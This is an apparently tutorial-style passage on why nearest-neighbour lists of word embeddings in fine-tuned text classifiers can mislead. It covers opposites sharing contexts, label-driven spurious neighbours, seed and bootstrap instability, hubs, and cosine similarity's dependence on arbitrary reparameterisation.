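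de Bodt and colleagues recommend using plots to find hypotheses and testing those hypotheses separately. For the politeness words, a first test is to compute the cosine similarities from all 300 numbers, before and after training, and see whether "could" and "would" really moved apart. Even if they did, the claim that "could" carries stronger sentiment concerns the network's output. Replacing "could" with "would" in a few hundred requests and measuring the change in the margin would test it directly.

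## Why neighbouring words need not share a meaning

Before fine-tuning, word vectors reflect which words occur in similar surroundings. Afterwards, they also reflect which words occur under the same labels. Words that share surroundings or labels usually have similar meanings, so most neighbour lists look sensible, but there are well-known exceptions. Readers still tend to take a neighbour list for a list of words with similar meanings.

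### How word2vec turns contexts into vectors

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning. The linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954, and J. R. Firth described a similar idea in 1957 in terms of the company that words keep. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) quotes Harris's example of "oculist" and "lawyer", which share some of their environments but not others. Harris held that how much two such words differ in meaning corresponds roughly to how much their environments differ, which leaves open in what way the meanings differ.

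Skip-gram with negative sampling, one of word2vec's training methods, pairs each word in a corpus with the words near it, called its contexts. Every word gets two vectors, one as a word and one as a context. For each pair in the corpus, the program also pairs the word with k random contexts. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

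In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this training aims for. The answer involves pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a context occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ) = log( #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) )

Here # stands for a count and N is the total number of word–context pairs. PMI is 0 if the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. If x is the dot product of the vectors for w and c, the part of the training objective that depends on this pair is

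#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × (#(w) × #(c) / N) × log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first term rewards a high x for the real pairs and the second a low x for the random ones. The sum is largest where its derivative is zero:

#(w, c) × σ(−x) = k × (#(w) × #(c) / N) × σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = exp(x), this gives

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. With a few hundred dimensions it is approximate, and training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

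If two words have the same PMI with every context, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two word vectors must then be identical. The argument is weaker for words whose PMI values are only similar, and Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that the method brings similar words together, although in practice it does. But PMI is calculated only from counts, so two words with opposite meanings and the same contexts get the same vector.

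### An example with three adjectives

Suppose a small corpus contains three adjectives, each with the following counts for four context words:

| Word | film | very | acting | news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| bad | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| excellent | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

If we use the raw counts as vectors, the cosine similarity of "good" and "bad" is 114 / (11.22 × 10.25) = 0.99, while that of "good" and "excellent" is only 68 / (11.22 × 7.28) = 0.83. "Good" and "bad" describe the same things and both follow "very", but people rarely write "very excellent". This difference in usage lowers the similarity of "good" and "excellent" more than opposite polarity lowers that of "good" and "bad".

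"Good" is still closer to "bad" than to "excellent" when PMI replaces counts. Suppose the corpus has 10,000 word–context pairs, each of the four context words accounts for 100 of them, and the adjectives have no other contexts. The PMI of "good" and "film" is then log(8 × 10,000 / (20 × 100)) = 3.69. With k = 5, word2vec would fit a dot product of 3.69 − log 5 = 2.08. "Excellent" never occurs with "news", so their PMI is minus infinity. Researchers often replace negative PMI values with 0, which here gives a similarity of 0.99 for "good" and "bad" and 0.94 for "good" and "excellent".

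### Synonyms, opposites, categories and topics

A word's neighbours can be synonyms, opposites, members of the same category (such as "cat" and "dog") or words from the same topic (such as "car" and "petrol"). Cosine similarity gives a single number that doesn't distinguish these relations. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), in *SimLex-999*, built a test set to separate similarity from association. They recruited 500 native English speakers to rate 999 word pairs for similarity, with instructions that explained similarity through synonyms and contrasted it with association. Most of the pairs also had an association score from an older experiment, based on how many people wrote down the second word when they saw the first. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 10, for some of the relations that the dictionary database WordNet records.

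| Relation | Example | Similarity | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | vanish, disappear | 7.70 | 1.57 |
| Members of one category | cat, dog | 4.94 | 0.82 |
| Part and whole | blade, knife | 3.93 | 0.89 |
| Opposites | smart, dumb | 1.72 | 2.99 |

Opposites have the lowest similarity in the table and the strongest association.

Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between word2vec's cosine similarities and the human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.26 on the 333 most strongly associated pairs. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.67. The same word2vec vectors reached 0.66 on WordSim-353, an older and widely used test whose raters were told to treat opposites as similar. In that test, "coffee" and "cup" score higher than "car" and "train", and "Maradona" and "football" get 8.62 out of 10. A good result on WordSim-353 is therefore no evidence that a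 word's neighbours mean the same as the word.

### How the definition of context changes a list

The training program has a setting for what counts as a word's context. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, trained three sets of vectors on English Wikipedia. The first used the words within five positions on either side, the second used those within two, and the third used grammatical relations found by a parser. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of two gives "discovers" the contexts "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with". The grammatical version drops "Australian", adds "telescope", and records "scientist" as the subject and "star" as the object.

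| Word | Window of five | Window of two | Grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood | evernight, sunnydale, garderobe | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts |
| florida | gainesville, fla, jacksonville | fla, alabama, gainesville | texas, louisiana, georgia |

The wide window gives words from the same topic, such as characters from the Harry Potter books and cities in Florida. Grammatical contexts give words from the same category, here other schools and other American states. The narrow window's results fall in between. For "batman", all three lists consist mostly of superheroes, so the effect varies from word to word.

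The neighbours of "turing" under grammatical contexts are "pauling", "hotelling", "heting", "lessing" and "hamming". Every name ends in "-ing", and Levy and Goldberg suspect that the program that labels parts of speech made mistakes with them, presumably by treating the names as verb forms. So although most of these are scholars, the vectors may not encode the profession.

Training on grammatical contexts raised the correlation with SimLex ratings from 0.26 to 0.35 on strongly associated pairs, while narrowing word2vec's window from ten words to two made almost no difference. Neither change reliably separates opposites, because words like "good" and "bad" modify the same nouns in the same grammatical role. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that even methods that can tell similarity from association generally fail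 to tell synonyms from opposites.

### How often sentiment words have opposites as neighbours

In *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured how common neighbours like Kim's "good" and "bad" are. They used a lexicon in which people had scored 13,915 words from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). For each word, they found the ten nearest neighbours within the lexicon and counted those of opposite polarity. "Good" had two, "bad" and "lousy". On average, 24.3% of a word's ten neighbours had the opposite polarity with word2vec vectors, and 24.0% with GloVe, another widely used set.

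If the lexicon were evenly split, random neighbours would have the opposite polarity half the time, so the vectors hold a good deal of information about sentiment. The 24% may also overstate the problem, because the measure appears to divide the scale at 5, so a word scored 5.1 and a neighbour scored 4.9 would count as opposites.

Yu and colleagues then moved each word's vector towards the neighbours with the most similar sentiment scores, which reduced the share to 14.4% for word2vec. They used the same lexicon to make the changes and to measure the result, so some reduction was almost guaranteed. Classification accuracy is a more independent test, and Kim's network improved only from 87.2% to 87.9% on the Stanford film-review sentences, or about 13 more correct out of 1,821.

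### When neighbours share a label

Fine-tuning reduces this confusion by separating words that occur under opposite labels, but it can also make unrelated words neighbours because they occur under the same label.

Suppose a shop sells kettles from an invented brand, Zentro, and they leak, so nearly every review that mentions the brand is negative. Nearly every review that contains the word "idiotic" is negative too. Suppose also that pre-training sets the first two numbers of each word vector, with the first high for kitchen products and the second high for words of judgement. Training on the reviews changes only the third number, which starts at 0 for every word.

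| Word | Before | After | Similarity to "Zentro" before | Similarity to "Zentro" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zentro | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −2) | – | – |
| kettle | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.45 |
| idiotic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −2) | 0 | 0.80 |
| superb | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | −0.80 |

The nearest neighbour of "Zentro" changes from "kettle" to "idiotic". People use the brand name and the insult differently, but both words helped the classifier predict the same label.

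In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), Chew, Lin and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in RoBERTa, a transformer. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted", while those of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable".

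To measure the change, they took the 100 nearest neighbours of each word before and after fine-tuning and ran them through a second classifier, trained on an unbiased selection of reviews. For "movie", fine-tuning on the biased selection changed the predicted probability of a positive label by 67.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.09 points for the unbiased selection. For "film", which means much the same but had no artificial link to a label, the change was 0.03 points with either selection. The labels therefore caused the shift, not fine-tuning alone.

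The biased classifier got 95.7% of similarly biased test reviews right, but only 53.3% of ordinary reviews that mentioned the chosen words. Chew and colleagues also trained a version in which they froze the language model and trained only the final classifying layers. Its neighbour lists could not change, yet its accuracy still fell from 89.5% on the biased reviews to 77.3% on the ordinary ones. The final layers had evidently learned part of the shortcut on their own. The filters of a text network with static vectors could likewise learn to treat "Zentro" as a sign of a bad review.

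The effect also occurs without artificial selection. In film reviews, the neighbours of "Spielberg" changed from similar-looking names such as "spiegel" and "goldberg" to "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a set of online comments, 94% of the comments mentioning "Canada" counted as toxic, and the word's neighbours changed from other countries to words such as "hypocrisy" and "stupid". The names of frequent posters in the newsgroup experiment may have become class markers in a similar way.

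### What a tidy list of praise words leaves open

Suppose the fine-tuned neighbours of "superb" are ten words of praise. All ten also mark positive reviews, so the list does not show that the network represents praise. Most words with a strong link to the positive label probably are words of praise. If 95% of them are, and the neighbours are a random draw from that group, the probability that all ten are praise is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A word like "Spielberg", which marks positive reviews but is not praise, may be a little further down the list.

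The same list could also appear if training had hardly moved the word vectors, because the vectors for words of praise were already fairly close together before training.

Words on which the two descriptions disagree can help to decide between them. "Spielberg" is a sign of a positive review but isn't praise. In a collection full of sarcasm, "brilliant" could be a sign of a negative review, even though its dictionary meaning is positive. If the neighbours of "superb" include "Spielberg" but not "brilliant", the vectors follow the labels. One can find such words by comparing each word's polarity in a sentiment lexicon with the share of positive labels among the training texts that contain it. The comparison should leave out rare words, because their label shares depend on only a few texts.

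### Lexicons and intruders

A lexicon can also check complete neighbour lists. The measure from Yu and colleagues, the share of neighbours with the opposite polarity, is worth computing both before and after fine-tuning. In fine-tuned lists, it also helps to count neighbours that the lexicon rates as neutral or does not contain, which would include "Zentro". A fall in opposites together with a rise in neutral words suggests that training has grouped words by label. A general lexicon can be wrong about a particular subject, though, since "unpredictable" may be praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car.

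To automate the search, Chew and colleagues ranked words by how much the predicted labels of their neighbours changed during fine-tuning. For film reviews, human annotators agreed that six of the top ten words were irrelevant to the correct label. Across three data sets, they agreed that 40% to 53% of the top 50 words were irrelevant. The ranking helps in choosing which words to examine, but about half of the words it suggests are false alarms.

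A word-intrusion test measures whether people can see what the words in a list have in common. Annotators get a few of a word's neighbours and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and try to pick out the intruder. With four neighbours and one intruder, an annotator who guesses will be right a fifth of the time. Over 20 lists, that annotator will find four intruders on average, and eight or more about 3% of the time.

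The result depends heavily on the choice of intruder. Kim's static list for "bad" contains "good", "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy". If the intruder is "Tuesday", almost everyone will find it, and the list will pass even though "good" is the opposite of "bad". An intruder such as "excellent" tests polarity better, because annotators can't tell it from "good" if the list mixes praise and criticism. If annotators keep wrongly choosing "Zentro" from a list of insults, the word may be there only because of its labels.

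A high score from annotators shows that a list makes sense to people, but not that training produced the pattern, so the same annotators should also rate lists made from the vectors before fine-tuning.

### Pushing opposites apart

If an application needs neighbours that mean the same, one can change the vectors directly. Counter-fitting, the method that Mrkšić and colleagues introduced, starts from finished word vectors, a list of synonyms and a list of opposites. With distance defined as d = 1 − cosine similarity, it minimises the sum of three costs:

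- for each pair of opposites, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the vectors are at right angles;
- for each pair of synonyms, d, which disappears once they point the same way;
- for each pair of words that were close to begin with, max(0, new d − old d), which keeps the rest of the space from falling apart.

In the example with three adjectives, "good" and "bad" have a distance of 0.01 and would receive a penalty of 0.99. The penalty for "good" and "excellent" would be only 0.17 if the list gives them as synonyms.

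Counter-fitting with 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms took less than two minutes on a laptop. The neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe vectors included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" before counter-fitting, and were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford" afterwards. The correlation with the SimLex ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, and using only opposites from WordNet raised it to 0.52. Counter-fitting also corrected eight of 17 pairs whose similarity was badly wrong in another set of vectors, including five that were in neither list.

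The method needs ready-made word lists, a serious limitation in many languages. As an alternative for Turkish, *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) proposes a classifier that labels word pairs as synonyms, opposites or members of the same category, and so can filter out the opposites. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduces a successor to counter-fitting that still relies on lists but also accounts for how each listed pair relates to other words.

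Counter-fitting does not help interpret a classifier. If a neighbour list contains no opposites after counter-fitting, that reflects the dictionaries used, not what the classifier learned. If the classifier starts from counter-fitted vectors and fine-tunes them, its neighbour lists reflect a mixture of word contexts, dictionary entries and training labels.

### Opposites in newer models

Cosine similarity is still an unreliable sign of shared meaning in larger models. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes work on a very large graph of Turkish synonyms, notes that opposites and words from the same category can score as high as synonyms, and cites evidence that transformers have the same problem. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tested whole sentences in older and newer models. Replacing a word with its opposite, or negating it, changed the sentence vectors less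 than expected, perhaps because the other words stayed the same.

The vectors of neighbouring words may still encode how their meanings differ. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms from opposites in three language models. They then trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal states to sort word pairs into synonyms, opposites, two kinds of category relation and unrelated pairs. In Llama 3.1, the largest of the three models, the best classifier recognised 98% of opposites and 74% of synonyms. Kim's static network could also distinguish "good" from "bad", although they were neighbours.

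Cao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about opposites. In their tests of several language models, synonyms and opposites were harder to recognise than relations with a direction, such as "bird" to "animal" or "leg" to "body". The difference in method probably matters. Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence, such as "Consider A and B together", so the model could infer the relation while processing the sentence. Cao and colleagues took the two words from separate sentences, which is closer to the comparison used to make a neighbour list. They also tested only nouns, with just 137 pairs of opposite senses, whereas many of the clearest opposites are adjectives.

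### Use in context as part of meaning

A defender of neighbour lists can reply that this view of meaning is too narrow, because how people use a word is part of what it means. "Good" and "bad" apply to the same things, can answer the same question about a film and lie on one scale, as "cold" and "hot" do. The SimLex raters gave opposites low scores because their instructions defined similarity through synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues accept part of this point. They describe opposites as related but not similar, and don't expect vectors that capture similarity better to capture relatedness better too.

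The reply supports a modest claim about static lists, that neighbours occur in similar surroundings and therefore often share a topic, a category or a scale. It doesn't show that one neighbour can replace another without changing what a sentence says, or that a classifier treats them alike, which has to be checked with slot scores. The stronger view, that meaning is nothing more than use in text, is also open to doubt. Cao and colleagues regard their results as possible evidence against it, because a model that learns from text alone seems to pick up some relations much better than others.

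The reply helps much less for fine-tuned lists. The labels are judgements about whole reviews, and no English speaker uses "Zentro" and "idiotic" in the same way. Saying that the two words have the same use for the classifier is a claim about the network, and replacing one word with the other in real reviews would test that claim better than measuring the distance between their vectors.

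## How far neighbour lists depend on the run, the corpus and the measure

Training the same model twice on the same text, changing only the random seed (the number that determines every random choice in training), often produces different neighbours for the same word. An interpretation of a neighbour list is worth little if a second run would not support it. Comparing the lists from several runs shows how much of a list is stable.

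### Measuring agreement between two lists

The simplest measure is the share of one list that also appears in the other. Two top-ten lists with six words in common have an overlap of 0.6. The Jaccard index, which Boggust and colleagues used to compare lists before and after training, divides the shared words by all the different words in the two lists, here 6/14 = 0.43. For two lists of equal length, either measure can be computed from the other:

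Jaccard = overlap / (2 − overlap)

overlap = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard)

Overlap and the Jaccard index are easy to confuse. Two lists of ten words that share six have an overlap of 0.6 but a Jaccard index of 0.43, which sounds much worse. Both measures ignore the order of the words. Two random lists of ten from Kim's vocabulary would share only about 0.006 words on average. An overlap of 0.2 is far above chance, but it still means that eight of the ten words change from one run to the other.

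### Training again on the same text

Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, trained word2vec three times with identical settings on five-word sequences from Google Books. They did this for English fiction and for German books, each from two periods. The table shows the share of words that had the same nearest neighbour in all three runs, using skip-gram with negative sampling.

| Texts | After 1 pass through the texts | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
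|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| German, 1900–1904 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| German, 2005–2009 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Even in the best case, the three runs disagreed on the nearest neighbour of 43% of words. Those runs were trained on 4.7 billion five-word sequences, far more text than any set of labelled reviews. Some disagreements are harmless, such as "child", "child" and "mother" for "parent". Others would change a reader's conclusion, as with the common word "romantic", for which the runs gave "lazzaroni" (a historical name for poor people in Naples), "fanciful" and "melancholies".

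The three models' correlations with human similarity ratings were almost identical, so models can score equally well on such a benchmark and still differ on individual words.

Fixing the random seed makes a neighbour list reproducible, but the list still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. Hellrich and Hahn call this "faux reliability". The static vectors in text classifiers have the same weakness. Many researchers download the same word2vec file, so their static neighbour lists agree because they come from a single training run, and nobody can tell from that file which neighbours would appear again in a second run.

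Larger vectors are unlikely to solve this. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026), which reviews earlier work on word embeddings, reports that the stability of neighbours often stops improving at around 300 dimensions, the size Kim used.

### What makes a word's neighbours unstable

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, tried to predict which words have stable neighbours. They measured a word's stability as the overlap between its lists of ten nearest neighbours in different models. In three word2vec models trained on New York Times arts articles, any two lists for "international" shared four words on average, a stability of 40%.

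They then compared lists for 2,521 words across many pairs of models, which could differ in training text, algorithm and vector size. A linear regression on properties of the words, texts and algorithms explained 30% of the variation in stability. Lists agreed more when both models were trained on the same kind of text, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec. Stability also varied by part of speech, averaging 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. The low figure for punctuation is another reason for caution about Kim's neighbours for the comma. These averages appear to include pairs of models trained on different texts, so they probably understate how closely lists from two runs on one text would agree.

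The most surprising result is how little word frequency explained. Removing it from the regression left the explained variation at 30.1%, and raw frequency alone explained only 0.8%. Wendlandt and colleagues conclude that frequency is not a major factor, although their own plots show that rare words are less stable. Two features of the analysis may explain the discrepancy. A linear model of raw counts treats the step from 10 to 110 occurrences like the step from 10,000 to 10,100, and the first probably matters much more. The regression also included the point in the training text at which each word first appears, and common words tend to appear early. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) argues that most of the reported factors, including part of speech, are tied to frequency directly or indirectly. A minimum word count is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee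 stable neighbours, because words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable.

Wendlandt and colleagues also used their word2vec vectors in a recurrent network that labels parts of speech. The network was 95.5% accurate when training could adjust the vectors and 85.0% accurate when they were fixed. When the vectors could be adjusted, those of unstable words generally moved furthest. If text classifiers behave similarly, a word's neighbours may change a lot during fine-tuning partly because its starting vector was poor, and not only because the word matters to the task.

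### Resampling the documents

Changing the seed doesn't change the text, but the text is itself a sample, and another month of reviews would have contained other products and complaints. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, compared these sources of variation on six collections: sports and music articles from the New York Times, two Reddit forums and the opinions of two US appeals courts. For each collection and each of four algorithms, they trained 50 models on the documents in a fixed order, 50 on the documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples. To make a bootstrap sample, they drew as many documents as the collection contains, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some documents appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

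Shuffling the documents between runs produced little more variation than keeping them in a fixed order. Bootstrap sampling produced more variation for all four algorithms, so the similarities depended on which documents were in the collection. The effect was larger for small collections, and for samples of whole documents rather than single sentences. If a word occurs thirty times in one court opinion and hardly anywhere else, its neighbours depend on whether that opinion is in the sample.

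Antoniak and Mimno print the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in seven bootstrap samples from one of the courts. One list includes "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", another "incarceration", "visit" and "birthday", and a third "stepfather", "groin" and "jaw". No word appears in all seven lists. Pairs of lists share an average of 2.3 words, and three pairs share none. They chose this example to show how much the lists can vary, and the neighbours of other words varied less. With GloVe vectors from a science forum, "selection" was the nearest neighbour of "evolution" in all seven samples they print.

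Retraining 50 times takes a lot of computation for large collections. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) presents GloVe-V, which estimates standard errors for GloVe's similarities and can show how uncertain a list of neighbours is. Its results can differ from the bootstrap's because the two methods measure different things. If a rare word is used the same way in many documents, its neighbours may barely change between bootstrap samples even though its vector fits the data poorly. The opposite can happen with a word concentrated in a few documents. For a text classifier, the bootstrap is usually the better choice, because the network is small enough to retrain and the bootstrap also covers the effect of the labels.

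### Words that appear in too many lists

Some words appear in almost every other word's neighbour list. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call such points hubs and count, for each point, how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because every list has k places. In a space with few dimensions, most counts are near k, but with many dimensions a few points can appear in a very large number of lists while many others appear in none.

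They showed this with 10,000 random points and lists of five neighbours, using straight-line distance. The skewness of the counts is 0 if they are spread symmetrically and rises when a few are very high. For normally distributed points, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. A central point is somewhat closer to the rest of the data than other points are, and Radovanović and colleagues prove for normally distributed data that this difference grows with the number of dimensions. Real data often form several clusters, in which case hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. In fine-tuned word vectors, words of praise may form such a cluster, and a word near its centre could appear in the neighbour lists of many others without being especially similar to any of them.

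Cosine similarity doesn't reliably prevent hubs. It did for normally distributed points centred on zero, where no direction is special. But among 50 real data sets, the most skewed neighbour counts (skewness 8.8) came from 2,000 film reviews represented by their word counts and compared by cosine similarity. Word vectors can also produce hubs if they share a direction, since a word close to that direction is similar to all the others.

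One can check this by computing the top-ten list for every word in the vocabulary, counting how many lists each word appears in, and printing that count next to each neighbour. If "film" is in 900 lists and "tedious" is in twelve, we learn very little about "dull" from finding "film" among its neighbours, and much more from finding "tedious".

Some hubs are legitimate. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the hubs among language models' predictions were common tokens that the models had good reason to predict often. Comparing vocabulary items with each other is closer to making a neighbour list, and in those comparisons some models did have hubs that were merely a nuisance.

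Word frequency can also distort the similarities themselves. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between BERT's vectors understates how similar people judge frequent words to be, even after allowing for words with several meanings. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the result may not apply to word2vec, but it is still a reason to compare similarities only among words of about the same frequency.

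### The same classifier with different neighbours

Even if every training run produced the same activations, the neighbour lists could differ, because changing the word vectors and filters together can alter the cosines between word vectors without changing any activation.

Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every word vector x by A, and multiply the weights w of every slot by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The new slot score is

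(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w·x

which is the old slot score. The activations, pooled values and class probabilities are therefore also the same for every possible text. But the dot product of two word vectors x and y changes from xᵀy to xᵀAᵀAy. The cosines all stay the same only if A does no more than rotate or reflect the space and stretch it equally in every direction.

If A = diag(1, 10), A multiplies the second number of every word vector by 10, and its inverse transpose divides the second number of every slot by 10.

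| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of word 1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Vector of word 2 | (1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
| Slot weights | (2, 3) | (2, 0.3) |
| Slot score of word 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Slot score of word 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity of the words | 0.98 | 0 |

The two words go from near-identical to unrelated, and no experiment on the classifier's outputs could detect the difference.

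Adding the same vector to every word, including padding, has a similar effect if each filter's bias changes to compensate. In the example from the first section, "good" is (2, 0) and "bad" is (−2, 0), so their cosine is −1. Adding (10, 0) to every word changes these vectors to (12, 0) and (8, 0), and their cosine becomes 1. Lowering the example filter's bias from 0 to −15 restores all its activations.

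word2vec has the same freedom before any classifier is involved, because its training objective depends only on the dot products of word vectors and context vectors. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that with K dimensions there are K × K ways to vary the vectors without affecting the fit, which makes 90,000 for vectors of 300 numbers. According to Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, one set of word vectors may therefore beat another on a similarity test largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

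Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Under one common training objective, one can stretch any dimension for the items and shrink it for the users without changing a prediction. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

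In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the vectors in a hidden layer of two trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer to compensate, which left every prediction the same. The average Jaccard index between an image's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72 in both networks. This means that about 16% of neighbours changed, not roughly 28% as Cain states, because a Jaccard index of 0.72 corresponds to an overlap of about 84%. With a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the index fell to 0.63 and 37% of images got a new nearest neighbour.

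### Why training still prefers some solutions

The derivation shows which networks are equivalent but doesn't show which of them training will produce. Fine-tuning starts from the word2vec vectors and changes them in small steps, so it is very unlikely to stretch one dimension tenfold. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also distinguishes between equivalent solutions. Steck and colleagues show that if the penalty applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. They leave open whether that solution gives the best similarities.

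*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies in the training objective, not the measure. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the dimensions can't be rescaled freely, because stretching one would change the length of at least some vectors. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the optimiser and the regularisation have already fixed one of the possible scalings. Kim's word vectors could have any length, so Bouhsine's defence doesn't cover their neighbour lists.

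Bouhsine regards the angles between such vectors as products of the path that training took, not of the data. In a fine-tuned classifier, that path begins at the word2vec vectors, so the neighbour lists reflect where the vectors started and how training moved them, as well as what the classifier does. This makes the lists useful for studying training, but a conclusion about the classifier's behaviour requires other evidence. The starting point can also vary. In *Context Staircase* (2026), small networks whose training differed only in the seed ended up with visibly different arrangements of token vectors.

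Cain suggests computing cosines after whitening, a transformation that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. Subtracting the average vector first makes the whitened cosines the same for all the equivalent versions described above. But whitening gives a direction that no filter uses the same importance as one that every filter uses.

### Comparing words by their slot scores

Comparing words by their slot scores, which multiplying by A leaves unchanged, better shows how similarly the classifier treats them. Each word has one score for every slot of every filter, so Kim's 300 filters, with 1,200 slots in total, give 1,200 scores per word. If two words have the same 1,200 scores, swapping one for the other in any text leaves the classifier's output unchanged, even if their vectors differ. For recommender systems, Steck and colleagues similarly propose comparing users by the model's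 predictions for them instead of by their learned vectors.

The shift in the "good" and "bad" example does affect slot scores, because it adds the same amount to every word's score in a given slot. Subtracting each slot's average score over the vocabulary removes this effect.

Slot scores have the same scaling problem as output weights. Multiplying a filter's weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but gives the filter far more influence on the comparison. In the small network from the first section, with the example filter and its mirror image, "good" has the slot scores 1, 2, −1 and −2, and "very" has 2, 0, 2 and 0. Leaving the averages aside, their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first filter's weights by ten changes the scores to 10, 20, −1 and −2 for "good" and 20, 0, 2 and 0 for "very", which raises the similarity to 0.44.

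In a two-class network, multiplying each slot score by the difference between the filter's weights for the two classes fixes this problem, because the factor of 10 cancels. Each result is the number of points the word contributes to the margin from that slot, provided that max-pooling selects the n-gram and its activation is positive. Straight-line distance suits these numbers better than cosine similarity, because the size of a contribution matters as well as its direction. With more classes, each pair of classes needs its own set of numbers.

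The distances between words are still partly arbitrary. Replacing one filter with two identical copies, each with half the output weight, doesn't change the network's predictions, but it halves the filter's contribution to the squared distance between two words. The comparison also includes slots in which a word never appears. The high score of "crt" in the "still working perfect" filter was essentially random, and such scores can make two words look misleadingly similar or different. Leaving out slots where neither word ever occurs in a selected n-gram would remove the worst cases. The scores still change from one training run to the next, because each run learns new filters.

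### Which neighbours to report

The remedy for this variation is to retrain the classifier several times and report only the neighbours that recur. Antoniak and Mimno found that about 20 bootstrap samples are enough for stable averages. Hellrich and Hahn also considered combining several runs, but thought it would take far too long for their collections, since one pass through the largest took five days. A text classifier with one layer of filters trains much faster, so 20 bootstrap samples of the labelled texts, each with a different seed, should be practical. A few more runs on the full training set, changing only the seed, show how much of the variation comes from the seed.

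For each probe word, the report should give the share of runs in which each neighbour appears in the top ten, the mean and standard deviation of its similarity, and the number of other lists it appears in. The cutoff for counting a neighbour as recurrent, such as 80% of the runs, has to be fixed beforehand.

A cutoff of 80% removes every word from the seven lists for "pregnancy", and we should conclude that the collection is too small to show what the word's neighbours are. A simple majority keeps "abortion", "surgery", "visit" and "tenure", which each appear in four of the seven lists. "Tenure" probably comes from employment cases, so even a recurrent neighbour may reflect the subject matter of the documents. In Kim's table, the rule would probably remove "2,500" from the neighbours of the exclamation mark, because a new seed would give the mark a new random starting vector.

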